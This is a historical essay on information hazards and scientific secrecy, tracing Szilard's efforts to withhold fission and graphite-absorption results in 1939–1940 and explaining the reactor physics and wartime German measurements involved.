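# When scientists withhold research: nuclear fission, graphite moderators and the publication of AI capabilities research

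## What an information hazard is, and the physics behind the main case

In April 1940 Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi, physicists at Columbia University in New York, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs almost none. Their colleague Leo Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, because it showed that graphite, a common industrial form of carbon, could serve in a nuclear reactor, and Germany had physicists who could act on it. Fermi lost his temper, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to keep the work secret, and he did. Historians still dispute how much the silence hindered Germany, but the episode is the best-known case of scientists withholding a true result because they foresaw a harmful use for it.

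### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves aside falsehoods, though they can also do harm, as when a patient believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe. Because the definition concerns risk, a paper can qualify even if it never causes harm. *What are information hazards?*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, makes this point with the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology that later proves safe.

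The definition is very wide. Bostrom's examples range from weapons research to the spoiled ending of a film, and he does not try to weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not mean that anyone should suppress it.

Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which is one of Bostrom's examples because a well-prepared developer could work out the details alone. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done is dangerous in the same way. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Toby Ord (2022) describes the feasibility of atomic weapons as a single bit of information, yet one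 of the most important secrets of the war, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might never work. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme immediately after the bombing of Hiroshima showed that atomic weapons worked.

The carbon measurement counts as both data and an idea. It was a number, but a German reader would have concluded from it that graphite would work as a moderator. A rounded figure, or just the words "very small", would have revealed nearly as much.

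Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which the information is already public and the harm comes from pointing to it. An adversary must search among countless ways to do damage, so anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. Secrecy can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, and cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

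### Specific misuse paths and general caution

Bostrom's definition covers both well-founded and vague fears, but the difference matters for decisions about publishing. A specific misuse path is a chain of steps that someone can name in advance, leading from a particular result to a particular harmful use by someone able to carry it out. General caution is reluctance to publish work because it might somehow contribute to harm, when nobody has named such a path.

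An engineering department might produce two papers. The first reports that a magnet of a certain strength, touched to a certain spot, opens a common make of electronic lock that hospitals fit to their drug cabinets. A thief would need only to read the paper, buy the magnet and walk onto a ward to steal the opioids. The second paper gives a faster way to compute magnetic fields inside small devices. Its author hesitates to publish because better computation might one day help somebody design something harmful, but she cannot say who would design it, what it would be or how her method would help.

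The first author can leave out the strength and the position, warn the manufacturer, and print the full result once the hospitals have changed their locks. The second author may be right to worry, but she has no detail to cut or date to wait for. She can only publish or keep silent, and she has little to help her choose.

Convergence Analysis makes a similar distinction. It suggests using only the term "potential information hazard" when there is no specific reason to expect harm, and it advises against applying the stronger label to, for example, all biological research. The distinction is not always clear, because a path to harm can have a missing step or a step that only seems likely. The Columbia case had a gap of this kind, and explaining it requires some physics.

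### Fission and the chain reaction

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into smaller pieces when a neutron strikes it. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. Each fission releases energy and an average of about 2.5 neutrons. If some of these neutrons split other uranium nuclei, which then release more neutrons that do the same, the result is a chain reaction.

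Whether the reaction lasts depends on how many of those 2.5 neutrons cause another fission. Physicists call the average number that do *k*. If *k* is exactly 1, every fission leads to one more and the reaction runs steadily, as in a reactor. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is above 1, it grows, and after *n* generations a single fission has led to *k*ⁿ others. Ord notes that a useful release of energy requires scaling up from a single atom by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which takes 67 generations if *k* = 2.

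A reactor can therefore lose at most 1.5 of every 2.5 neutrons, because one has to cause the next fission. Some escape through the surface, uranium captures others without splitting, and the remaining materials in the reactor absorb some too.

### Why the neutrons must be slow

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element that behave alike chemically but have different numbers of neutrons in the nucleus. Only 0.72 per cent of it is uranium-235; almost all the rest is uranium-238. Eram Rizvi's lecture course *Nuclear Physics and Astrophysics* gives the energy each nucleus gains by absorbing a neutron and the energy it needs to split. Uranium-235 gains 6.5 million electronvolts (MeV) and needs 6.2, so even a very slow neutron can split it. Uranium-238 gains only 4.8 MeV and needs 6.6, so the neutron must supply the other 1.8 MeV as energy of motion. Neutrons released by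 fission carry about 2 MeV on average, so some of them can split uranium-238 at first, but they soon lose energy in collisions, and after that uranium-238 can only capture them without splitting.

Physicists express the chance of such events as an area, called the cross section. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2025) explains it with the example of a marksman shooting at a barn wall. Nobody can say how likely a hit is without knowing more, but doubling the wall's area doubles the likelihood. The unit is accordingly called the barn, which equals 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and a millibarn (mb) is a thousandth of that. An absorption cross section measures how readily a nucleus captures a neutron.

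A slow neutron is far more likely to split a given uranium-235 nucleus than to be captured by a given uranium-238 nucleus. *Slow neutrons*, from the French educational site La Radioactivité, gives cross sections of 584 barns for splitting uranium-235 and about 2 barns for capture by uranium-238. Weighting each by the isotope's share of natural uranium gives about 4.2 (0.0072 × 584) for splitting and about 2.0 (0.9928 × 2) for capture. A slow neutron in natural uranium is thus roughly twice as likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus as to be captured by uranium-238, although uranium-238 is some 138 times as common. Nave's *Water as Moderator* compares the slow neutron to a gentle putt, which sinks a golf ball a few centimetres from the hole when a full drive would not.

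A moderator is the material that slows the neutrons. They lose part of their energy each time they bounce off its nuclei, falling from about 2 million electronvolts to about 0.025 electronvolts. Light nuclei work best, since a neutron that hits a heavy one rebounds with nearly all its energy. Uranium-238 is especially likely to capture neutrons at a range of intermediate speeds, so builders of graphite reactors keep the uranium in separate lumps, and most neutrons slow down away from it. Szilard came up with the best arrangement, a lattice of uranium spheres inside the moderator, in July 1939.

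Ordinary water slows neutrons quickly, but its hydrogen captures too many of them for a reactor that runs on natural uranium. Heavy water, whose hydrogen is a heavier form, captures far fewer, but hardly anyone produced it in 1940. The moderator that the Columbia group studied was graphite, which manufacturers already made for industrial electrodes. Graphite is a stack of single-atom layers of carbon; "graphene", a word that sometimes appears in retellings, means just one of those layers.

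### How boron spoils graphite

A neutron needs rather more than a hundred collisions with carbon nuclei to slow down fully, and afterwards it wanders through the graphite until it meets uranium or something captures it. A small chance of capture at each collision therefore adds up. For conditions like those of the wartime experiments, Park and colleagues compute that a carbon nucleus has a cross section of 4.93 barns for scattering a slow neutron and 3.15 mb for capturing it, which works out at nearly 1,600 bounces for every capture. (The standard reference value for capture, which assumes a somewhat different spread of neutron energies, is 3.8 mb.)

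One way to measure so small a quantity is to place a neutron source in a large block of graphite and find out how far the slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them. This distance is the diffusion length, *L*. The absorption cross section then follows from

σₐ = 1 / (3 *N*² σₛ *L*²)

where *N* is the number of atoms in a unit of volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section. The farther the neutrons get, the less the graphite absorbs. With the modern values above and a typical density, the diffusion length in pure carbon comes to about 58 centimetres.

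The method can go wrong in two ways. The experimenter has to take σₛ from another measurement, and if that value is too low, the graphite appears to absorb more neutrons than it does. The diffusion length also depends on impurities in the block, so an experimenter who wants the figure for carbon alone has to subtract the impurities' share of the absorption.

Boron is by far the worst of these impurities. Its absorption cross section is 767 barns, about 200,000 times the reference value for carbon, so five boron atoms among a million carbon atoms double the absorption. Park and colleagues list 310 parts per million of iron and half a part per million of boron as typical impurities in unpurified graphite made from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. At those levels, the boron absorbs about two and a half times as many neutrons as the iron.

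Boron is also hard to remove from graphite and easy to overlook. Heating graphite to about 3,000 °C drives off much of the metal but leaves most of the boron, partly as a very stable carbide. In the 1940s the usual test for impurities was to burn a sample in air and examine the ash. But some of the boron sits inside the carbon layers and escapes as a gaseous oxide when the graphite burns, so the ash contains less boron than the graphite did. Chemists did not fully understand this process until the 1950s, so a competent physicist could measure impure graphite, correct for the impurities found in the ash, and still attribute boron's neutron absorption to carbon.

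### From a reactor to a bomb

A reactor is not itself a bomb. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. An explosive needs concentrated material that fast neutrons can split, such as uranium-235. But uranium-235 is chemically identical to uranium-238, and Ord puts the cost of separating them at about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

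A reactor can produce bomb material without isotope separation. When uranium-238 captures a neutron without splitting, it turns into neptunium and then plutonium. Plutonium splits much as uranium-235 does, and because it is a different element from uranium, the two can be separated chemically. The captures that count as losses in the neutron budget therefore also produce the plutonium. In the American programme, the uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs.

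The withheld number could lead to harm because low absorption makes a graphite reactor possible, a reactor can produce plutonium, and plutonium can be used in a weapon. Nobody at Columbia seems to have known about the plutonium step in April 1940. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, predicted the new element in a paper that he sent to Szilard in late May, and all the major powers began work on reactors before they knew that a reactor could produce material for a bomb. According to the American government's 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the Columbia group had concluded by June 1940 that graphite and uranium would probably give the easiest chain reaction. But the report's chapter *Statement Of The Problem* records that physicists still could not decide that summer whether a chain reaction was possible at all.

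In April, Szilard could describe a path from one number to a working reactor and name an adversary whose physicists could follow it. He also strongly suspected what would come after the reactor. His account was less complete than the case of the thief and the magnet, but it was specific enough to show which number to withhold from publication and from whom.

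## The neutrons released by fission, 1939: an agreement that failed

Szilard began trying to keep chain reactions secret in 1934, almost five years before anyone knew of a nuclear reaction that could sustain one. He was a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin soon after the Reichstag fire of February 1933. That September, in London, he read that Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist in Britain, had dismissed talk of industrial atomic energy as moonshine. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he realized while crossing a street that a large enough mass of some element could sustain a chain reaction if the element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. He did not know which element would do this, but he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he could guess at the consequences.

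### The secret patent and the proposal of 1935

Szilard started applying for British patents in March 1934. One, on making radioactive elements with neutrons, was published in December 1935. Another, which he wanted to keep secret, described the chain reaction and the critical mass, the quantity of material below which the reaction dies out. British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown, which could then keep it secret. Szilard went to the War Office's research establishment at Woolwich to explain his ideas in person, but Coombes (1935), its Director of Artillery, replied that the War Office saw no reason for secrecy. The Admiralty accepted the patent, and it stayed secret until 1949, when the Ministry of Supply (1949) wrote to Szilard that there was no longer any reason for the restrictions.

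A patent normally makes an invention public, so it was an odd way to keep an idea secret, and Szilard gave different reasons for it at different times. In his memoirs, he said he wanted to keep the idea from getting out. In the letters of Cockcroft and Szilard (1936), he told the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft that disinterested scientists might use such patents to gain some influence over a dangerous development, and that he did not regard them as his own property. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, recorded in 2014, the historian Alex Wellerstein suggests a third reason, that Szilard hoped military officials would have to examine the idea closely and might then pay for research. Whatever his reason, the patent could not prevent a German physicist from having the same idea.

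Szilard needed other physicists to cooperate, so in 1935 he wrote to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. According to Weart, who draws on Szilard's papers, Szilard proposed that physicists share results in a "dangerous zone" only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

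The leading British physicists did think it too early, and with some reason. Szilard had shown only that a chain reaction would follow if a certain kind of nuclear reaction existed, and nobody knew of one. His first candidate was beryllium, because according to the published masses its nucleus was heavy enough to break into two other particles and a neutron. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable. When Szilard suggested testing a large block of it, the physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, but might in Russia. Other versions of the scheme relied on hypothetical clusters of two or four neutrons. Wellerstein told Grace that no experiment supported any of these speculations, and that people who thought Szilard something of a crank in 1934 were perhaps right.

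Secrecy also went against the scientists' principles. According to Weart, even those who felt most responsible for the uses of their discoveries believed that interfering with open criticism would slow science down and corrupt it. Szilard's patents made matters worse because they suggested that he was after money. He could name the later steps from a chain reaction to a bomb, but not the reaction that would start the chain, so he was asking his colleagues to give up open publication on the basis of a guess.

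Szilard himself acted on one such guess. In a letter to Cockcroft dated 21 May 1936, he explained that he had not published some observations from January because the simplest interpretation involved a neutron with four times the usual mass. He called one implication of such a particle "rather frightening", but admitted that he was quite likely exaggerating. Withholding the observations did not protect anything, because the chain reaction that physicists eventually achieved used ordinary neutrons.

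### Fission supplies the missing reaction

On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he visited his friend Eugene Wigner in Princeton and learned that Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission. In his memoir notes, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), Szilard recalled seeing at once that the two fragments would be too heavy for their electric charge and would have to shed neutrons. If they shed enough, uranium would be the element he had been looking for. On 26 January 1939 he cabled the Admiralty to cancel the withdrawal.

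Szilard wanted to reach the two people most likely to have the same thought, Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris, but a fever kept him in bed for a week or more. Meanwhile, Fermi raised the possibility of a chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that the matter ought to stay secret. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!"

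Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. He said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him he put it at ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. As Szilard saw it, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

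On 2 February Szilard wrote Joliot a tentative letter, several copies of which are in the correspondence of Joliot and Szilard (from 1937). He explained that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication and whether to ask colleagues in England and France to do the same, but they had decided nothing. Szilard would send a cable if they reached a decision, and his letter was only meant to help Joliot understand it.

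Neither Joliot nor his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski replied. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did. He said he was working on uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help to find a post for an Italian refugee scientist, but he did not mention secrecy. As Weart points out, the French had every reason to conclude that Szilard was acting alone and that Fermi would publish first if they withheld their results.

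### Two laboratories find the neutrons

It was hard to tell whether fission released neutrons, because an experimenter had to bombard uranium with neutrons to make it split. Szilard and Walter Zinn therefore used slow neutrons for the bombardment and looked for fast ones coming out. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium, whose gamma rays knock slow neutrons out of beryllium. On 3 March 1939 he and Zinn saw the fast neutrons. Fermi's group borrowed the same source and found them with a different experiment. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look only just possible.

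They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later Szilard met Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, in Washington. Szilard and Teller wanted to keep the papers unpublished. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but after a long argument he accepted that he was in the minority and agreed to ask the journal for an indefinite delay.

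Then they learned that Halban, Joliot and Kowarski had already published a note in *Nature* reporting that uranium released neutrons when it split. The French team had waited several weeks for the promised cable and, as Kowarski later recalled, assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea.

Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the French had not said how many neutrons each fission released, and that whether a chain reaction was possible depended on this number. He also argued that Joliot would have to give way if Columbia stayed silent, because the Americans would go on reading his results while he saw none of theirs. This would have put pressure on Joliot only if he thought he could gain something from the American results. Fermi was unconvinced, and they left the decision to Pegram, who took his time over it.

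### The proposal of 31 March

Szilard's friends used the delay to look for allies. Victor Weisskopf, an émigré Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, drafted a telegram to him with Szilard and signed it on 31 March. He told Halban that the American physicists had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* before the French note appeared but had agreed to hold them back, and he asked whether Joliot would do the same.

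The scheme improved on the 1935 one. Physicists would still send papers to journals, and the date of receipt would establish who had found a result first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the results in manuscript. A physicist who took part would keep his priority and his access to other people's work, and would only give up public credit for a time. Weisskopf did not say who would decide when it was safe to print.

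He sent the same proposal to Blackett and asked him to get *Nature* and the *Proceedings* of the Royal Society to join. He described the chance of grave misuse in Europe as remote but not negligible. Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac at Cambridge for support, and warned that the Americans were willing but knew they might lose out if scientists elsewhere published first. Blackett, who had been discouraging about beryllium, promptly agreed, and so did Cockcroft. Both journals seemed likely to cooperate.

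Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and doubted even more that physicists could hide important results from military experts when so much was already public. He went along with the plan anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing on the subject without consulting him, though Weart thinks he did not post it straight away.

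Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Szilard's circle also recruited Maurice Goldhaber at Illinois and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Tate saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put anyone new to the subject in touch with the circle. By early April, the French were the main group that had not agreed to the plan.

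### Why the French refused

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had just learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about work by Richard Roberts of the Carnegie group.

This was a misunderstanding. Roberts had seen neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, when the fragments decay radioactively. These delayed neutrons are too few to sustain a chain reaction, as the news release had noted they might be. But the French had very probably also seen a second release, of 16 March, which wrongly described their discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's. It looked to them as if the secret was out and the Americans had taken the credit. Szilard cabled back that Roberts's neutrons were harmless and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that he had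 studied the question and favored publishing now.

Besides the news release, Weart found several other reasons in what members of the French team later remembered. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. He and his colleagues hoped to develop industrial nuclear power, and they might have trouble raising money for it if others published first. Like Bohr and Fermi, they expected no atomic bomb for many years. They were right about the kind of bomb physicists then had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and plutonium was unknown. They also doubted that private manuscripts could circulate through four countries without reaching Germany or the Soviet Union.

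Above all, they could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, its only backers were two Central European refugees loosely attached to the Columbia physics department. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American scientist might have changed their minds. Fermi had written to Joliot in February, but he did not believe in the plan himself.

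Joliot gave Szilard a shorter explanation on 19 April. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons, and that he refused only because scientific journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained what the phenomenon meant for energy. He did not mention priority or funding. A scientist might well leave these out when writing to a colleague who had just asked him to give them up, so the later recollections are probably more complete.

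Joliot added that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it included every laboratory likely to take up the question. Some of those laboratories were in Germany, and Szilard's plan was meant to leave them out. Weart judges that the plan came very close to succeeding. He may be right about the misunderstanding over Roberts, which another week of cables could have cleared up, but more cables could not have met Joliot's condition.

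Pegram decided soon afterwards that Columbia should publish. Weart writes that Pegram did not know how much support Szilard had found outside France. Szilard's notes give another reason. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the news had spread too far to contain. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, under a promise of secrecy, and Goldhaber had spoken freely to Rabi because Rabi belonged to the Columbia group. If Szilard was right about this, Pegram took Goldhaber's knowledge as evidence of a leak when Goldhaber was part of the plan to keep the results secret.

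### The April paper and its effects

On 7 April, the day that Weart gives for the last exchange of cables, the French sent *Nature* a paper estimating that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Szilard had wanted to keep this number secret. The journal published the paper on 22 April.

The French estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission was too high, since the true value is about 2.5. It implied that a reactor could lose 2.5 neutrons per fission instead of 1.5. The French paper was right that a chain reaction was possible, but it made one look considerably easier than it was, whereas Columbia's estimate of about two made it look barely achievable.

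Weart credits the paper with convincing many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and to start experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Both countries soon had research programmes with official support. The paper may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium, but Weart is less sure of this.

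### Was there still a secret to keep?

Fermi and Bohr had argued that it was too late for secrecy, and much of what they said was true. Physicists everywhere knew of fission, the March note had established that it released neutrons, and newspapers were printing stories about atomic explosions. German scientists could understand as well as anyone why the number of neutrons released per fission mattered.

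Yet Harteck, Groth and Joos wrote to Berlin only after the April paper, in which a respected laboratory reported enough neutrons per fission for a chain reaction. They had not written when they heard of fission, or when they learned in March that it released neutrons. The timing favours Szilard's view that knowing which question to ask is different from knowing the answer, especially for someone who has to persuade a ministry.

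It is harder to judge how long silence would have lasted. Withholding a result works only until someone else discovers it independently, and two laboratories had found the neutrons within weeks of each other. But the experiment required ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, and Weart says no third group was then attempting anything similar. German physicists would surely have measured the number of neutrons eventually. The plan might have delayed them by some months, which was not negligible with war less than five months away.

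Publication had a benefit, because it also prompted Thomson to start work. British scientists later did more than Szilard to start the American bomb programme, as Wellerstein told Grace, because they persuaded American science administrators in 1941 that a bomb was practicable. But under the plan of 31 March the British would have received the French result in manuscript, so they could have had it without Germany getting it too, provided nobody leaked it.

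### The secrecy of wartime

In July, Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists had not yet raised the really dangerous questions, and that they might still establish "a second line of defense" by stopping certain kinds of publication later. The failed campaign made physicists think about secrecy and prepared the way for the review committee that American physicists set up in 1940.

The war brought about the secrecy in Europe that Szilard had failed to secure. From September 1939, according to Weart, scientists in France, Britain and Germany withheld their work on fission and on any other subject with even a remote military interest. They included Joliot's group, which in April had refused to keep one number from the Germans. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) describes four short papers on uranium fission that the British government sent to the Royal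 Society in November 1940, with a covering letter explaining that they could not be published because of secrecy.

Szilard had proposed a shared arrangement, but each country at war had closed its own journals separately, and physicists in neutral America published almost as freely as before. In April 1940 Szilard wrote to Joliot again from New York. He had heard that Germany was preventing publication on uranium and continuing the work in secret, and he asked whether the French had also adopted a new policy.

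## The neutron absorption of graphite, 1940

When Szilard wrote that letter, he was already withholding work of his own. In February 1940 he had finished a long paper on reactors made of uranium and carbon. In it he calculated in detail how such a reactor would behave and concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. Weart believes that the paper would have greatly stimulated reactor research in several countries if the *Physical Review* had printed it.

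### Szilard's paper and Anderson's thesis

Szilard sent the journal a short version on 6 February and the full paper on 14 February. He asked Tate, the editor, to have the printers wait for his telegram before setting the short version, because the government had shown some interest in the subject and he wanted to consult Washington as a courtesy. In April Tate accepted the full paper and asked him to shorten it. Szilard agreed, but on 23 May he asked Tate to hold both manuscripts until nobody objected to their publication. He said Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's uranium committee, had asked for the delay. But according to Weart, the committee was leaving secrecy to the physicists, and after the war Szilard described the delay as his own request.

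Szilard kept his priority without publishing anything, as under the plan of March 1939. When he found an error a few days after sending the paper, he mailed himself a photocopy of the corrected page so that the postmark would prove the date. The secrecy was harder to end than to start. When he tried to publish the paper in 1946, the Army asked him to wait.

Anderson was still a graduate student and had more to lose. In late April Szilard persuaded him to hold back his doctoral thesis, on the absorption of neutrons in uranium, which was already in proof. Szilard had already written to Briggs that physicists who had not yet made a name should not have to give up publication without compensation, and had suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries. The committee was largely inactive and did very little about his proposal.

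### The measurement at Columbia

Szilard's calculations depended on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which nobody had measured well. In July 1939 he had told Fermi that they should perhaps favour heavy water until they had reliable information about carbon. He wanted four short tons (about 3.6 tonnes) of the purest graphite available, and apparently no American customer had ever ordered so much at once. The National Carbon Company and the United States Graphite Company both supplied some. Park and colleagues think the Columbia physicists probably used United States Graphite's product, which left less ash when burned.

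Anderson and Fermi arrived at a cross section of 3.0 mb. They considered water vapour and nitrogen from the air as possible impurities, but not boron. After Fermi's outburst over secrecy, Szilard did not press him. By the time Szilard next came to Fermi's office, Pegram had settled the matter.

A year earlier, Pegram had decided in favour of publishing the neutron papers. Weart does not explain why he changed his mind, but by April 1940 Germany was at war and Columbia did not need anyone else's agreement. In 1939 a rival laboratory in Paris had the same neutron result and could publish it at any time. This time nobody else was known to have measured carbon as well, so Pegram could keep the number secret by speaking to one colleague.

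### From the number to a weapon

Weart lists the discoveries that together made the atomic bomb possible. Those already in print by the spring of 1940 included the discovery of fission, the number of neutrons it releases and the role of uranium-235. Szilard, Joliot's group, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg and several Soviet groups had separately concluded from these findings that a reactor would work if somebody found a suitable moderator, but none of them had published that conclusion.

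A German physicist who had got this far still needed to know which moderator to use. If he learned that carbon absorbs few neutrons, he would have reason to choose graphite, the first step toward building a reactor and making plutonium for a bomb. The alternative, heavy water, came from only one large plant, in Norway, which at first produced about 10 kilograms a month.

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, compared the cost and labour of the Manhattan Project with what the German economy could have supplied. They concluded that Germany could not have separated enough uranium-235 for a bomb. It might just have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had started a large and determined project by about mid-1940. If they are right, Germany could only have built a bomb by first building a reactor, which no one at Columbia could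 have known. The Columbia figure for graphite's neutron absorption was relevant to building one, and Szilard wanted to withhold it in the months when a German project would have had to begin.

The Columbia physicists did not know whether their German counterparts lacked the number, or whether German industry could make graphite that was good enough.

### What German physicists already knew

From September 1939, the German Army Ordnance Office directed a group of nuclear physicists informally called the *Uranverein*, or Uranium Club. The group submitted its findings as secret reports, and Park and colleagues have translated those on graphite.

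Heisenberg's survey for the Army in December 1939, four months before Anderson and Fermi made their measurement, gave carbon an absorption cross section of 3 mb, the same figure they would obtain. His was a theoretical estimate, and he warned that such values could be wrong by 50 per cent or more. He thought that either heavy water or very pure carbon would work as a moderator. By the end of February he had calculated that even at 3 mb, pure carbon would not be sufficient, although arranging the uranium in plates might help.

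In April 1940, Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated how well a reactor made of alternating layers of uranium and carbon would multiply neutrons. He found that if carbon's absorption cross-section was 3 mb, the reactor would multiply them, but only about a tenth as well as one with heavy water. At 7.8 mb, it would not multiply them at all.

German physicists also knew about boron. In March 1940 Joos, who had written to the Reich Ministry of Education about uranium the year before, told the Army that carbon was the most promising moderator and boron its most dangerous impurity. He and Wilhelm Hanle, his colleague at Göttingen, had tested commercial carbons for boron by examining the light the carbons gave off when vaporized. An imported graphite contained about 100 boron atoms per million carbon atoms, and a current of 300 amperes did not drive the boron out. Only the carbons made from sugar and starch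 had less than one boron atom per million. Joos suggested having a chemical factory make a few kilograms of these for testing.

Walther Bothe, an experimental physicist at Heidelberg, made a first measurement that spring on a 70-centimetre cube of rather poor graphite. The result was imprecise but encouraging. In June he reported that the cross section of pure carbon might be below 3 millibarns, and he recommended testing an assembly of uranium oxide and carbon immediately. Hermann Schüler in Berlin had analysed the graphite and found calcium, titanium, vanadium and magnesium, but no boron.

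### Bothe and Jensen's experiment

Bothe and Peter Jensen repeated the measurement in January 1941 with a better material, electrographite from the Siemens Plania works, a grade made for industrial electrodes. Bothe thought it was probably the purest carbon produced in quantity. They built a sphere 110 centimetres across from closely fitting blocks, placed a radon and beryllium neutron source at the centre, enclosed the sphere in a rubber cover and lowered it into a tank of water.

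Some of the neutrons from the source passed out of the sphere, slowed down in the water and drifted back into the graphite. The more neutrons the graphite absorbed, the scarcer these returning neutrons would be towards the centre. Neutrons that had slowed down inside the graphite outnumbered the returning ones, so Bothe and Jensen took readings with and without a layer of cadmium around the sphere. Because cadmium stops slow neutrons, the difference between the readings came from the neutrons returning from the water.

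The detectors were thin sheets of aluminium coated with dysprosium oxide, which becomes radioactive when it captures neutrons. Bothe and Jensen left them in the sphere overnight, 6 and 50 centimetres from the centre, then measured their radioactivity. On average they found 1.36 times as many returning neutrons at the outer position as at the inner one, which corresponds to a diffusion length of about 36 centimetres. With Heisenberg's figures, the diffusion length would have been 61 centimetres and the ratio about 1.11.

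The absorption cross section follows from the formula given earlier, σₐ = 1 / (3 *N*² σₛ *L*²). The graphite had a density of 1.68 grams per cubic centimetre, which makes *N* about 0.084 × 10²⁴ atoms per cubic centimetre. Bothe took Heisenberg's value of 4 barns, or 4 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, for scattering. This gives

σₐ = 1 / [3 × (0.084 × 10²⁴)² × (4 × 10⁻²⁴) × 36²] ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻²⁷ cm²

or about 9.1 mb. (Park and colleagues give 9.2 mb; the difference is a matter of rounding.)

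This figure included absorption by impurities in the graphite. To find the impurities' share, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite, pressed the 3.3 grams of ash into a disc and measured how many neutrons the disc absorbed. If impurities in the ash had caused the whole difference between 61 and 36 centimetres, the disc should have absorbed about 25 per cent of the neutrons, but it absorbed only about 7 per cent. The ash accounted for only about 1.7 mb, and Bothe attributed the remaining 7.5 mb, give or take 1 mb, to carbon itself.

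He considered whether an impurity could have escaped during the burning, but reasoned that anything volatile would already have gone when Siemens made the graphite in a far hotter furnace. This was sensible, but it did not hold for boron, and Schüler's analysis had given him no reason to suspect that the graphite contained any.

Bothe's value of 7.5 mb was only just below Höcker's limit of 7.8 mb, and its uncertainty extended well above that limit. Bothe concluded that carbon, even with all its mineral impurities removed, could hardly serve as a moderator without enriched uranium.

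### Boron and the Army's decision

Hanle questioned this result within three months. In April 1941 he reported that the Siemens graphite contained 2 to 10 boron atoms per million carbon atoms. He calculated that 9 per million would explain the whole difference between Bothe's value and Heisenberg's. He also suggested that Bothe could have missed the boron because it forms an oxide that evaporates easily. In March 1942, after better measurements, he narrowed the range to 6 to 8 per million, which he said was about the smallest amount anyone could measure.

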